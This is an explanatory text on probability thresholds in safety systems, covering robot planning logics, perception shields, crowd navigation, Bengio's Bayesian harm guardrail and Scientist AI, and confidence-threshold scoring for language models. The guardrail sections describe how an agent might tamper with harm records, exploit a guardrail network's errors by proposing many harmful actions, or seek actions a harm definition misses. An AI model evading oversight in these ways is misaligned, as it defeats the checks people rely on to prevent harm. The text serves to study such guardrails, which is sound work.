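Temporal logics express requirements such as "always avoid collisions". *Distribution Temporal Logic* (Jones, Schwager and Belta, 2013) extends one to robots that are unsure of their state. Its formulas use "and", "or", "not", "next", "until" and "eventually" to combine two kinds of basic statement. A state predicate describes the world, for instance "the robot is in room 1". A belief predicate has the form f(b) < 0, where b is the robot's probability distribution over states and f is any function that turns b into a number. If f(b) is 0.95 − b(clear), the predicate is true when the robot assigns a probability above 0.95 to the door being clear.

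The function can also be the distribution's *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that is 0 bits when the outcome is certain and 1 bit for a fair coin toss. In one example, an agent keeps tossing a coin that lands heads with probability 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and names the most likely of the three values once the entropy falls below 0.8 bits. This requirement is fairly loose, since at exactly 0.8 bits the agent's degree of belief in its answer is between about 0.76 and 0.84.

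Jones and colleagues also simulated a rescue robot in a building with two rooms. The robot must carry a survivor to the other room if it assigns probability at least 0.9 to the survivor being in its room and at least 0.25 to the room being unsafe. By the formula for θ in the doorway example, 0.25 is the right threshold if a needless move does a third as much harm as a needed one does good. In 250 runs of 16 steps, a robot that changed rooms on a fixed timetable got all survivors to safety 86% of the time. The rate was 91.6% for a robot that stayed until the entropy of its beliefs about the room was low enough.

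### From a threshold to a safety margin

*Chance-constrained temporal logic*, which Jha, Raman and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Safe Autonomy Under Perception Uncertainty Using Chance-Constrained Temporal Logic*, is narrower but easier to plan with. Its formulas have three layers:

1. A linear statement a·x + b ≤ 0 puts the robot on one side of a straight line, such as a wall. Here x is the robot's state, and a and b come from its perception.
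2. "And" and "not" combine linear statements into a description φ of a region.
3. A *chance constraint* Pr(φ) ≥ 1 − δ requires the robot to be in that region with probability at least 1 − δ, which is θ. "And", "or", negation and "until" combine chance constraints, and "until" carries a time interval.

"Always" can be defined from these, so a designer can write

G[0,10] (Pr(a·x + b ≤ 0) ≥ 0.99),

which means that at every moment of the next ten seconds, the robot is on the right side of the wall with probability at least 0.99.

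The logic has two negations, one logical and one probabilistic. The robot that has read "clear" once and "blocked" once gives a probability of 0.826 that the door is clear. If θ is 0.95, the constraint "clear with probability at least θ" is false, so its logical negation is true. But its probabilistic negation, "blocked with probability at least θ", is false too. If θ were 0.1, the constraint and its probabilistic negation would both be true. Jha and colleagues proved that they can't both be true when θ is above 0.5.

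To see what a chance constraint demands of a planner, suppose the robot estimates that its side is m centimetres from a wall, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation σ. The probability that it is clear of the wall is Φ(m/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Requiring Φ(m/σ) ≥ θ is the same as requiring

m ≥ z(θ) × σ,

where z(θ) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability θ. The probability has disappeared, and the planner has only to keep an estimated distance above a fixed margin. For σ = 10 cm the margins are:

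| θ | z(θ) | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 cm |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 12.8 cm |
| 0.95 | 1.64 | 16.4 cm |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 23.3 cm |
| 0.999 | 3.09 | 30.9 cm |
| 0.9999 | 3.72 | 37.2 cm |

The margin grows slowly with θ, but no finite margin gives θ = 1, because a normal distribution allows errors of any size. The last rows depend heavily on the assumption of normal errors. If the robot mistakes one corridor for another once in a thousand times, its error on those occasions is several metres, and a 37 cm margin won't give it a probability of 0.9999.

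Now suppose the robot is 60 cm wide and the doorway is 1 m wide. Steering down the middle leaves 20 cm on each side, which is two standard deviations, so the robot has a 0.954 probability of getting through without touching the frame. It is allowed to pass if θ = 0.95 but not if θ = 0.99. To pass at 0.99, the standard deviation of its position estimate would have to be at most 7.8 cm.

The wall's position may be uncertain too. Sadigh and Kapoor (2015), in *Safe Control under Uncertainty*, treat the coefficients of the line as normally distributed, with mean w and covariance matrix Σ (the variances of the coefficients and how they vary together). At the point x, the linear expression then has mean w·x and variance xᵀΣx. By the same reasoning as before, the constraint becomes

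w·x + z(θ) × √(xᵀΣx) ≤ 0.

The margin now varies from place to place. Suppose the robot knows the wall's position beside it to within 5 cm, and the wall's direction to within 2 cm per metre, with independent errors. For θ = 0.99, the margin is 11.6 cm beside the robot but 48 cm at a point ten metres ahead. As the robot moves forward and measures again, the margin at that point shrinks. Sadigh and Kapoor therefore let the constraints change as data come in.

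When θ is above 0.5, standard solvers handle this kind of constraint efficiently. Obstacles make the search harder, because staying outside a box means being beyond at least one of its sides, and Jha and colleagues represent these alternatives with integer variables. *Shrinking Horizon Model Predictive Control with Signal Temporal Logic Constraints* (2017) uses a related conversion for systems subject to random disturbances, replacing chance constraints with linear constraints that are sometimes equivalent and sometimes more cautious. Planners can also search over beliefs directly. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026) describes this approach for exploration rovers and for aerial robots whose position is uncertain.

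### How a shield uses a belief

A motion constraint is useful only to a planner that accepts constraints. Many robots instead run a controller that learned from rewards by trial and error. A *shield* checks each action the controller proposes and blocks any that are too likely to be unsafe.

Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build a shield for a robot that can't see its state directly. They begin by supposing that it can. For every true state, they list the actions that keep the robot inside a safe set of states with at least a chosen probability, which is 1 in their experiments. While the robot runs, the shield then does the following at each step:

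1. It updates the robot's probability distribution over states, using the last action and the new output of the perception system.
2. For each action, it adds up the probabilities of the states whose list contains that action.
3. It allows the action if the total is at least β.

The number β is the threshold θ of a belief requirement in which "safe" means "on the list for the true state".

The update requires the perception system's error rates, which engineers estimate from a limited number of labelled examples. Scarbro and Mangal therefore compute a confidence interval for each rate and allow an action only if its total reaches β for every combination of rates within the intervals. One rule in the doorway example treats the prior the same way, requiring the probability to reach θ under every prior in a set.

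In their worked example there are two states, and an action is safe only in state 1. The robot's probability for state 1 lies between 0.4 and 0.6. It then gets a reading that has probability 0.7 to 0.9 in state 1 and 0.2 to 0.4 in state 2. In the worst case, the new probability is

(0.4 × 0.7) / (0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.538,

and in the best case it is 0.871. With β = 0.6 the shield blocks the action. A shield that used the middle of each range would compute 0.727 and allow it.

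With many states, the exact set of possible beliefs becomes too complicated to track, so the shield stores only a lower and an upper bound on each state's probability. It updates these bounds by solving linear optimisation problems. The bounds may be wider than necessary, which can make the shield block a safe action but never allow an unsafe one.

An older kind of shield ignores probabilities and tracks only the set of possible states, which amounts to the knowledge rule. The number of such sets can also grow exponentially with the number of readings that fit more than one state, as *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) points out.

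### Taxiing with an unreliable camera

Scarbro and Mangal compared shields on four simulated tasks. In one, an aircraft must follow the centre line of a taxiway for 20 steps. The model has five sideways positions, three headings and a failure state, and its error rates come from a neural network that reads camera images. When the shield blocked the controller's choice, the aircraft took a random action from those still allowed. If none was left, the run ended as "stuck". They tried nine thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95, with 200 runs for each setting. In the runs below, they drew the true error rates at random from the intervals.

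| Shield | β | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| possible states only | none | 9% | 91% | 0% |
| latest reading only | 0.85 | 64% | 0% | 36% |
| latest reading only | 0.95 | 8.5% | 91.5% | 0% |
| one belief from all readings | 0.90 | 36% | 1% | 63% |
| one belief from all readings | 0.95 | 35.5% | 15.5% | 49% |
| worst case over the intervals | 0.85 | 43.5% | 12% | 44.5% |
| worst case over the intervals | 0.90 | 25.5% | 21.5% | 53% |
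| worst case over the intervals | 0.95 | 34% | 26.5% | 39.5% |

The first row shows that no run finishes under the knowledge rule, because the camera almost never rules out enough states for any action to be certainly safe. A shield that uses only the latest reading either lets most runs fail or blocks nearly all of them, while up to 63% of runs finish with one that uses the whole history.

Guarding against the worst error rates reduced failures from about 36% to 25.5%, but fewer runs finished. Raising β from 0.90 to 0.95 then seems to have increased failures to 34%, though the difference is a little under two standard errors and may be chance. When Scarbro and Mangal searched for the error rates that caused the most failures, the same increase in β lowered failures from 33.5% to 27%.

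Results on the other tasks depended heavily on what the robot could see. In a balancing task with a different reading for nearly every state, every shield that could be run completed at least 97% of runs at its best threshold, and no runs got stuck. In a grid with 49 positions and only three possible readings, the worst-case shield with β = 0.95 let 5.5% of runs fail but left 80.5% stuck. In the fourth task, a vehicle has to avoid obstacles without running out of fuel, but can't see its fuel level directly. The shield with a single belief prevented all failures at β = 0.90 but left 84% of runs stuck. A shield that used only the latest reading, with β = 0.50, completed 97% and let 3% fail. Presumably the controller was already good at this task, and a shield that seldom interfered let it finish. The worst-case shield was too slow to run on this task. Even on the taxiway it took 83 milliseconds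 per decision, compared with about 9 microseconds for the single-belief shield.

### Sets that usually contain the truth

In *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025) apply the probability threshold to perception rather than to the action. *Conformal prediction* makes a neural network output a set of possible states instead of its best guess. The engineer uses images kept back from training to adjust the sets so that they contain the true state for a chosen share of new images, such as 95%. The shield allows an action only if it is acceptable in every state in the set.

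The 95% is a success rate for the network over all images, not a degree of belief about the image in front of the aircraft, and the sets may miss far more often in some positions than in others. The rate also holds only if new images resemble the ones used for the adjustment, which they may not, because a shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it sees.

Scarbro and colleagues tested the method with a small wheeled robot standing in for the aircraft in a simulator, using 5,500 camera images. They set the coverage of the sets to 0.95, 0.99 or 0.995. An action was acceptable if it left at least a 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 probability of avoiding failure over the next five steps, assuming good choices afterwards. They used the model checker PRISM to compute outcomes for runs of up to 30 steps. Higher coverage meant larger sets, fewer failures and more stuck runs. With coverage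 at 0.95, the robot could complete more runs than one that trusted the network's best guess, but at the higher settings it completed fewer.

Scarbro and Mangal later ran this shield against their own, with this network and runs of 20 steps:

| Shield | Setting | Failed | Stuck | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| conformal | coverage 0.95 | 75% | 0% | 25% |
| conformal | coverage 0.995 | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
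| one belief from all readings | β = 0.95 | 47% | 15% | 38% |
| worst case over the intervals | β = 0.90 | 32% | 46% | 22% |

The conformal shield had the fewest failures, but it achieved this by stopping most runs. It does not use earlier images, and it treats every state in its prediction set alike, however improbable.

### A limit on the whole journey

A third of runs can fail under a threshold of 0.95 because the threshold applies to each step, and a run has 20 steps. Scarbro and Mangal prove that if the true error rates lie within the intervals and the listed actions are certain to be safe, the aircraft stays safe for H steps with probability at least β to the power H. For β = 0.95 and 20 steps, this is only 0.358. The observed share of safe runs was 0.66, or about 2% failures per step if every run had lasted the full 20.

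Scarbro and colleagues give a similar bound for a robot that sees perfectly and never gets stuck. If no allowed action has a risk above λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. For λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, the bound is about 96%. Earlier shields gave no such bound because they compared each action with the safest one available. Such a shield always leaves the robot at least one action, but even the safest action may be dangerous.

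Chance-constrained temporal logic has the same limitation, since its probabilities apply to single moments. The formula with G[0,10] above doesn't require a probability of 0.99 that the robot stays clear of the wall for all ten seconds.

To limit the risk of the whole journey, a designer can set a *risk budget* and divide it among the steps, like the permitted doubt on the route with ten doors. Dividing a budget of 0.05 equally among 20 steps allows each step a risk of 0.0025, so the threshold per step is 0.9975. With σ = 10 cm, the margin beside a wall then rises from 16.4 cm to 28.1 cm.

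Dividing the allowed risk equally among the steps can rule out a route that is safe enough overall. Suppose one of the 20 steps takes the robot through the 1 m doorway, where its risk is 0.0455. That is far above the equal share of 0.0025, so the robot may not pass. But the designer could give 0.046 to the doorway and divide the remaining 0.004 among the other 19 steps. Each of those then gets about 0.0002, which raises the margin there to 35 cm. This hardly matters in a wide corridor, and the risk of the whole journey is still at most 0.05. Jha and colleagues let their planner choose the division, which finds better routes at the same overall risk.

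The uneven division raises the same objection as Alice's first rule in the firing squad: a low average can hide one bad step. Here a single step carries nearly all the risk. A designer can prevent this by adding a cap on each step, but the cap rules out some routes.

The robot can also track its risk as it travels. At each step, it estimates the probability that the step is unsafe and adds this to a running total, stopping before the total would exceed 0.05. If its estimates are accurate, their average at each step equals the failure rate there, so the probability of any failure on the journey is at most 0.05. Measuring more precisely can let the robot travel further within this limit. If it measures its position again at the doorway and reduces σ from 10 cm to 7 cm, passing through adds 0.0043 to the total instead of 0.0455.

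Adding up the risks of each step can be far too cautious when the same error persists from step to step. If the robot's map is shifted by a constant amount, a robot that clears the first metre of a straight wall will clear the rest. Twenty steps are then no riskier than one, and a margin of 16.4 cm would have been enough.

### The robot that freezes in a crowd

A robot among people has to predict where they will be, and its uncertainty grows with every second it looks ahead. When the surroundings get complex enough, the planner finds every way forward unsafe, and the robot stops or makes needless detours. Trautman and Krause (2010) called this the *freezing robot problem* in *Unfreezing the Robot*.

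The margins from earlier show how this happens. Suppose two people, each 60 cm wide, are walking with their centres 3 m apart, and the robot has to pass between them. That leaves 90 cm on each side of the robot. For θ = 0.99, with the permitted 1% risk split equally between the two people, each side needs a margin of 2.58σ, so σ can be at most 35 cm. If σ grows by 20 cm for each second of prediction, the robot may use a gap this wide only if it can get there within 1.75 seconds.

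Trautman and Krause argue that better prediction won't keep the robot from freezing, because uncertainty has little to do with the problem. When the two people are 1 m apart, they leave a 40 cm gap, and the 60 cm wide robot can't pass even if it knows their paths exactly. *Getting Robots Unfrozen and Unlost in Dense Pedestrian Crowds* (2018) also states that even perfect predictions of each person's path won't prevent freezing if the planner has no model of cooperation. People get through dense crowds because others shift a little to let them by, and a planner that predicts each person's path separately leaves out that response.

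The remedy is to predict everyone's movements together, including the robot's own. *Robot Navigation in Dense Human Crowds* (Trautman, Ma and colleagues, 2013) extends a model called interacting Gaussian processes. The model starts with a probability distribution over smooth paths for each person and for the robot, then gives low probability to combinations of paths in which any two of them come too close. In the combinations that remain likely, the robot moves forward and the people make room, so the robot can plan to use a gap that is currently too narrow. The researchers tested their algorithm in a study with 488 completed runs in dense human crowds.

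The drawback is that the robot's safety now depends on what other people do. Suppose 98 people in 100 make room and the other two are looking at their phones. A robot that can't tell them apart gives each person a 0.98 probability of stepping aside, so with θ = 0.95 it may head straight for someone looking at a phone. A figure measured in one crowd may also be wrong for a hospital or a school, and it may fall if people learn that the robot always brakes and stop making room. If the modeller treats people as adversaries in Halpern and Tuttle's sense, free to do anything, no θ above zero lets the robot rely on them. Testing can support only moderate thresholds. Even 488 runs without a collision would show, with 95% confidence, only that fewer than about 0.6% of runs end in one.

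One defence of the cooperative model is that pedestrians and drivers also rely on one another to cooperate, and a person who never did would freeze too. A designer could also limit the robot's reliance on cooperation by using the cooperative model to choose the route and a stricter check, which assumes no cooperation, to cover the next half second. A slow robot can still brake within that time. In the example, σ is only 10 cm half a second ahead, so a margin of 26 cm on each side is enough.

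*Frozone* (2020) avoids relying on cooperation by predicting where the robot would freeze and steering around that area, which works if there is space. It also points out that a robot that halts or hesitates in a crowd may be hit. The belief requirement so far has always permitted standing still. If standing still can cause harm, its probability of safety must also reach θ, and sometimes neither moving nor stopping will meet that threshold. The designer then has to specify what the robot should do, and the natural choice is the option least likely to cause harm, as in the earlier shields.

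## A Bayesian guardrail: blocking actions whose probability of harm is too high

A taxiway shield is computed from a given model of the taxiway, but nobody has such a model for a general AI system, which may meet almost any situation. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio has proposed a guardrail that would learn its model from data. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) works out what such a guardrail could guarantee.

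An estimator holds many hypotheses about the world. Each one gives probabilities for what the estimator will observe and for whether an action will cause harm. As data come in, the estimator updates the probability of each hypothesis by conditioning. When an agent proposes an action, the guardrail estimates the probability that it will cause harm and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a limit C. If the estimate is the estimator's degree of belief in harm, the guardrail is a belief requirement with θ = 1 − C.

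### Three hypotheses about one building

Suppose the robot at the door has C = 0.05. It has taken one reading at each of 20 doors and hasn't tried to pass any of them. Seventeen readings were "clear", including the one at the door in front of it. It considers three hypotheses:

- *Ordinary*: a tenth of the doors are blocked.
- *Half-blocked*: half the doors are blocked.
- *Glass*: 72% of the doors are clear, 11% are blocked in the usual way, and 17% are closed glass doors, which the sensor always reads as "clear".

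"Ordinary" and "glass" both predict that 86.5% of readings will be "clear", while "half-blocked" predicts 52.5%. The readings are therefore strong evidence against "half-blocked" but don't distinguish between the other two.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Probability after 20 readings | Probability of a crash at this door | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | 0.6 | 0.854 | 0.012 | 0.010 |
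| half-blocked | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.095 | 0.0004 |
| glass | 0.1 | 0.142 | 0.209 | 0.030 |

The robot's degree of belief that it will crash is the sum of the last column, 0.040. This is below 0.05, so a guardrail based on the average allows the action.

If the prior is accurate, then across many buildings with readings like these, about 4% of such passages end in a crash. But the robot works in only one building. If that building has the glass doors, the robot will crash at about 21% of the doors with a "clear" reading.

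Bengio and his co-authors compare the hypotheses to a committee of wise people, one of whom has the correct theory, though nobody knows which. If the committee averages its members' estimates of the probability of harm, the majority can outweigh the one who is right. Taking the most pessimistic member's estimate would never understate that probability, but one member with a far-fetched theory could block everything. They therefore look for a hypothesis that is pessimistic but still plausible.

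### A bound for independent data

The guardrail can find such a hypothesis by multiplying each hypothesis's current probability by the probability of harm it predicts. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product and uses that hypothesis's probability of harm as its estimate. In the table this is "glass", so the estimate is 0.209 and the guardrail blocks the robot.

Bengio and colleagues prove that this estimate eventually stops understating the true probability of harm, under four assumptions:

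1. The observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution.
2. The hypotheses can be listed, though the list may be infinite.
3. The true hypothesis is on the list and has a prior probability above zero.
4. No two hypotheses predict the same distribution of observations.

Under these assumptions, the probability of the true hypothesis approaches 1 as data accumulate, so from some point on it is higher than that of any other hypothesis. If the guardrail then picks a false hypothesis, that hypothesis has a lower probability than the true one but at least as large a product, so it must predict at least as much harm.

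The theorem doesn't determine when that point comes. Before then, the estimate can be far too low. Suppose a false hypothesis has probability 0.9 and predicts harm with probability 0.06, while the true one has probability 0.1 and predicts harm with probability 0.5. The products are 0.054 and 0.05, so the guardrail picks the false hypothesis and estimates 0.06.

The robot's building violates the fourth assumption, because "ordinary" and "glass" predict the same readings. The rule blocks the robot there, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this. The first assumption usually fails too, because an agent's observations depend on its past actions.

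### A bound for data that depend on the agent

For the general case, the paper drops the assumptions about independence and distinct predictions. It still requires the list of hypotheses to include the true one, with a prior above zero. Data seldom greatly reduce the probability of the true hypothesis. For any δ between 0 and 1, with probability at least 1 − δ, the posterior probability of the true hypothesis always stays above δ times its prior.

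The proof relies on the fact that 1 divided by the current probability of the true hypothesis never rises on average, whatever the agent does. Bengio and colleagues compare this quantity to a share price on which nobody can expect to profit. If the price had more than a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times its starting value, an investor could buy, plan to sell at that point and expect to gain. So the probability of the true hypothesis has at most a 5% chance of ever falling to a twentieth of its prior.

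The guardrail can therefore ignore hypotheses whose probability has become small enough. It ranks the hypotheses from most to least probable and keeps each one whose probability is at least α times the combined probability of itself and everything ranked above it. Its estimate is the highest probability of harm that any remaining hypothesis predicts. If α is less than δ times the prior of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, this estimate is at least as high as the true probability of harm for every action at all times.

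In the robot's building, the least likely hypothesis had a prior of 0.1. For the guarantee to hold with probability 0.95 whichever hypothesis is true, α has to be below 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005.

| α | Hypotheses the guardrail keeps | Estimated harm | Verdict with C = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | ordinary | 0.012 | pass |
| 0.004 | ordinary, glass | 0.209 | blocked |
| 0.001 | all three | 0.209 | blocked |

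α sets the trade-off between caution and usefulness. At α = 1, the guardrail keeps only the most probable hypothesis. As α approaches zero, it includes less plausible hypotheses and blocks more actions. The limit C separately sets how much estimated risk is acceptable.

With α = 0.004, more readings from the same sensor will never allow the robot to pass, but other evidence can. Suppose a person inspects 17 further doors that read "clear" and finds that all of them really are. This would be unlikely in the building with glass doors, so the probability of "glass" drops to just below the cut-off. The estimate then falls to 0.012, and the robot may pass.

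The paper also proves a simpler bound, the largest product divided by δ times the prior of the truth. If "glass" is true, this gives 0.030/0.005, or about 6, which is useless here because a probability can't exceed 1.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these rules on a simulated *bandit*, a standard problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among slot-machine arms with unknown payoffs. Each of the ten arms had a known list of ten features, each 0 or 1, and one hidden list of ten zeros and ones determined which features paid. An arm's average reward was the number of positions at which both lists had a 1, and each payout varied around that average with a standard deviation of 1. The agent started with equal probabilities for all 1,024 possible hidden lists and learned from its rewards. It chose arms at random but favoured those it expected to pay more.

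The bandit exploded and ended the episode if a single payout exceeded a limit of about 4.1, the average reward that the best arm could be expected to have. The probability of an explosion per pull was about 0.02 for an arm with an average reward of 2, about 0.13 for an average of 3, and about 0.45 for an average of 4. The researchers wanted this conflict between reward and safety. Episodes also ended after 25 pulls or if the guardrail blocked every arm.

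They compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, with several values of C:

| Guardrail | Explosions | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| knows the true hypothesis | almost none at low C, many at C = 0.1 | generally higher than with the average |
| average over hypotheses | none at low C, frequent at higher C | generally lower than with the true hypothesis |
| largest product | few | low |
| plausible set, α near 0 | few | low |
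| plausible set, α near 1 | frequent | higher, until early explosions at C = 0.1 reduce it |

With intermediate values of α, the plausible-set guardrail performed much like the average. Sometimes it had more explosions and less reward, and sometimes the reverse, so the experiment doesn't show that the cautious bound gives a better trade-off than the average. Changing α did move the guardrail between blocking almost everything and blocking almost nothing.

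Explosions still occurred at C = 0.1 even when the guardrail had the hidden list, because the limit applies to each pull, just as the taxiway shields' threshold applied to each step. The arms have whole-number averages, so at this limit that guardrail allows only arms with an average of 2 or less. Pulling an arm with an average of 2 for the whole episode still causes an explosion about 35% of the time.

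In a separate test, an agent pulled arms at random with no guardrail and no explosions, and the researchers checked how often the estimate was at least as high as the true risk. Each hidden list had a prior of 1/1,024, so the theorem guarantees that the estimate is high enough 95% of the time only if α is below about 0.00005. The estimate was high enough much more often than the theorem guarantees, even for large α, but mostly because of arms that weren't very dangerous. For arms with a true risk of 0.5, the estimate was usually too low when α was large. A designer who tunes α by how often the bound holds overall could therefore end up with a guardrail that fails on dangerous actions.

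### When the truth is left out of the prior

All the paper's theorems require the true hypothesis to have a prior probability above zero. Suppose the robot had never considered glass doors. "Ordinary" predicts the readings as well as the truth does, so with α = 0.2 the robot would estimate a risk of 0.012 when the true risk was 0.209. With α = 0.001, the guardrail would also keep "half-blocked" after 20 readings and estimate 0.095, which is high enough to block the robot but less than half the true risk. With more readings, "half-blocked" would drop out too, and the estimate would fall to 0.012.

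The estimator may not even converge. Suppose an action causes harm whenever a fair coin lands heads, but the estimator considers only two hypotheses, that heads has probability 0.9 or that it has probability 0.1, and gives them equal priors. Each head multiplies the odds in favour of 0.9 by nine, and each tail divides them by nine. When tails outnumber heads by three, the odds are 729 to 1 in favour of 0.1. With α = 0.01, the guardrail then drops the other hypothesis and estimates the risk as 0.1, when it is actually 0.5. Bengio and colleagues prove that in such a case the estimator swings for ever between near-certainty of one hypothesis and near-certainty of the other. A smaller α only delays the failure, because tails will eventually outnumber heads by any given margin.

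The paper notes that if the data are independent and the true hypothesis is missing, the probabilities concentrate on the hypotheses that come closest to predicting the observations. This helps only if those hypotheses also predict harm well, and the "ordinary" hypothesis doesn't in the building with glass doors.

An unsigned forum post, *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, argues that the guarantee is circular because it requires the list to contain the truth. Confirming this would mean checking that the system's model of the world is adequate, which the guarantee was supposed to make unnecessary. The post calls the theorems genuine and treats the circularity as a problem still to be solved rather than a refutation.

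*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by using a very large list of hypotheses. They can be written in natural language, mathematics and computer code of any length, so the list can include every known scientific model. A hypothesis's prior probability falls exponentially with the length of its description.

That makes a prior of exactly zero much less likely, but the 2024 theorem then requires a tiny α. If the true hypothesis takes 1,000 bits to describe and has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, a 95% guarantee requires an α below about 10⁻³⁰². To drop a false hypothesis of the same length, the guardrail would then need about 1,000 bits of evidence, equivalent to 1,000 coin tosses that the true hypothesis predicts with certainty and the false one gives even odds. A large dataset can supply that much evidence against most false hypotheses,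 but not against one that fits all the data and is wrong only about harm. A single hypothesis that wrongly predicts harm in this way could therefore block an action indefinitely.

### Defining harm and estimating it

The 2024 paper treats harm as an event that either happens or doesn't. Developers need a source of data about harm, which the paper leaves to future work, but they don't have to write down a rule for it. They could also describe harm in ordinary language and let the hypotheses include different interpretations of the description.

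"Harm occurred" and "the system recorded harm" agree as long as the recording works. Data from that period can't distinguish the two readings, so an agent might learn to tamper with the records. If α is small, the guardrail will, with high probability, keep both readings until the recording first fails. It can therefore block the first attempt at tampering if the "harm occurred" reading counts tampering as harmful.

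The 2026 paper leaves it to people to define what counts as a harmful event. It acknowledges that a definition able to withstand strong optimization would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI, but argues that its own definition needn't be that good because only the guardrail uses it. This is a fair answer for a predictor with no aims of its own, but a weaker one when the guardrail faces an agent that searches for actions the definition doesn't cover.

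Computing the probabilities is another obstacle, because nobody can update every hypothesis about the world exactly. One of the 2024 paper's authors agrees, in a forum post introducing it that is also titled *Can a Bayesian oracle prevent harm from an agent?*, that obtaining such an estimator is probably the hard part. The paper suggests training a neural network to approximate the probabilities. Bengio argues in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that such a network can get closer to the exact answer as computing power grows, so the same growth that makes agents more dangerous could also make the guardrail more reliable.

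However, the theorems don't cover the network's errors. The paper lists these as an open problem, including the possibility that an agent learns to exploit them. If the network wrongly passes one harmful action in 1,000 and its errors are independent, an agent that proposes 1,000 different harmful actions has a 63% chance of getting at least one through. Finding the plausible set is also much harder than estimating the average, because the guardrail has to search for the worst remaining hypothesis while the agent waits.

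The 2024 paper does not bound how much the guardrail might overestimate harm. To reduce excessive blocking, the paper suggests a mentor who shows the agent harmless ways to act. The person who inspected the doors helped the robot in a similar way, by ruling out the hypothesis that was blocking it.

### Scientist AI

The guardrail is part of a larger programme to build a *Scientist AI*, which Bengio and others propose in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025). The system would explain and predict the world without pursuing goals in it. Its training objective would be independent of its interactions with the world, so that training gives it no reason to influence events. LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded to build the system, expects it to assist with research and oversee AI agents.

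The 2026 paper sets out the safety argument for the predictor at the system's core. Developers would label its training data to distinguish "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating them. Training would reward it for matching the correct Bayesian probabilities and never for what happens after someone uses its answers.

Its guardrail uses the predictor's own probability of harm, which averages over hypotheses, instead of searching for a pessimistic hypothesis as the guardrail in the 2024 theorems does. It withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by more than a set limit, compared with staying silent. This can give odd results. With a limit of 1, the guardrail would block an answer that raises the probability of harm from 0.0001 to 0.001, because that adds 2.3 to the log-odds. It would release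 an answer that raises the probability from 0.4 to 0.5, because that adds only 0.4, although this answer adds over a hundred times as much risk as the first.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that staying silent is safe, and that answers that individually pass the guardrail don't add up to too much risk over a whole deployment. They note that developers would have to check the second assumption for each system, perhaps by dividing a risk budget among the answers.

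Under the paper's main theorem, the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor is at most R × C_bad. A predictor is dangerous if its answers would cause too much extra harm even behind the guardrail. If untrained, randomly initialised predictors are grouped by how far they are from the correct probabilities, R is the largest share of dangerous ones in any group. C_bad is the largest factor by which training can multiply the share of dangerous predictors in a group. The theorem follows in a few lines once C_bad exists, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small. According to the paper, neither can be computed directly in practice.

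The case for a small R is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. The paper's example is a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that would have to misjudge 100 critical messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each mistake, and the mistakes were independent, the share that made all of them would be 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰. This figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. But the mistakes may not be independent, since one shared blind spot could cause all 10,000 of them, just as the robot's sensor misreads every glass door.

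A commenter on *Superintelligent agents pose catastrophic risks*, a forum page about the 2025 paper, objects that the line between predictors and agents is too sharp, since a program that rates chess moves becomes a chess player as soon as someone treats its top-rated move as its choice. The 2026 paper accepts that a system built around the predictor can be an agent, and its guarantee doesn't cover such systems. It claims only that any goals in such a system would sit in separate code that people can inspect.

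### What exists in late 2026

LawZero has money and computing power, but the full Scientist AI is still being built. Bengio launched the organisation in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (November 2026). The governments of Canada and Germany have since provided CAN$300 million, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). In July 2026 the chip maker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) plans to use to train and evaluate core components. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* describes the immediate goal as a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

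The bandit experiment tested the guardrail's rules with exact probabilities over 1,024 hypotheses, which is very different from having a neural network judge open-ended actions. The 2026 paper reports no experiments, and it specifies what the labelling of the training data must achieve but doesn't give a finished algorithm for it. LawZero's research page also features an experiment in which language models detected when researchers had disturbed their internal activity, but that doesn't measure how well a guardrail blocks harm.

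LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) says the safety case depends on assumptions that still need to be tested experimentally. To test the claim that dangerous predictors are rare, it proposes training many networks from random starting points and searching for dangerous ones among those with similar errors. Finding many would refute the claim, but finding none wouldn't prove it, because the search might have missed them.

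## Language models told to answer or act only above a stated confidence

The guardrail in the bandit experiment computed its probabilities exactly. A language model has no explicit prior to update, and its confidence is a learned estimate. The user can state the threshold in words, next to the question.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, proposed putting such thresholds into the tests that developers use to compare models. Most of these tests, including nine of the ten popular ones in the paper's survey, give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Guessing can therefore raise a model's score but never lower it. A model that guesses a stranger's birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of scoring a point, while one that answers "I don't know" has none.

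Under the proposal, each question comes with an instruction to answer only if the model is more than t confident. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points. If an answer is correct with probability p, its expected score is

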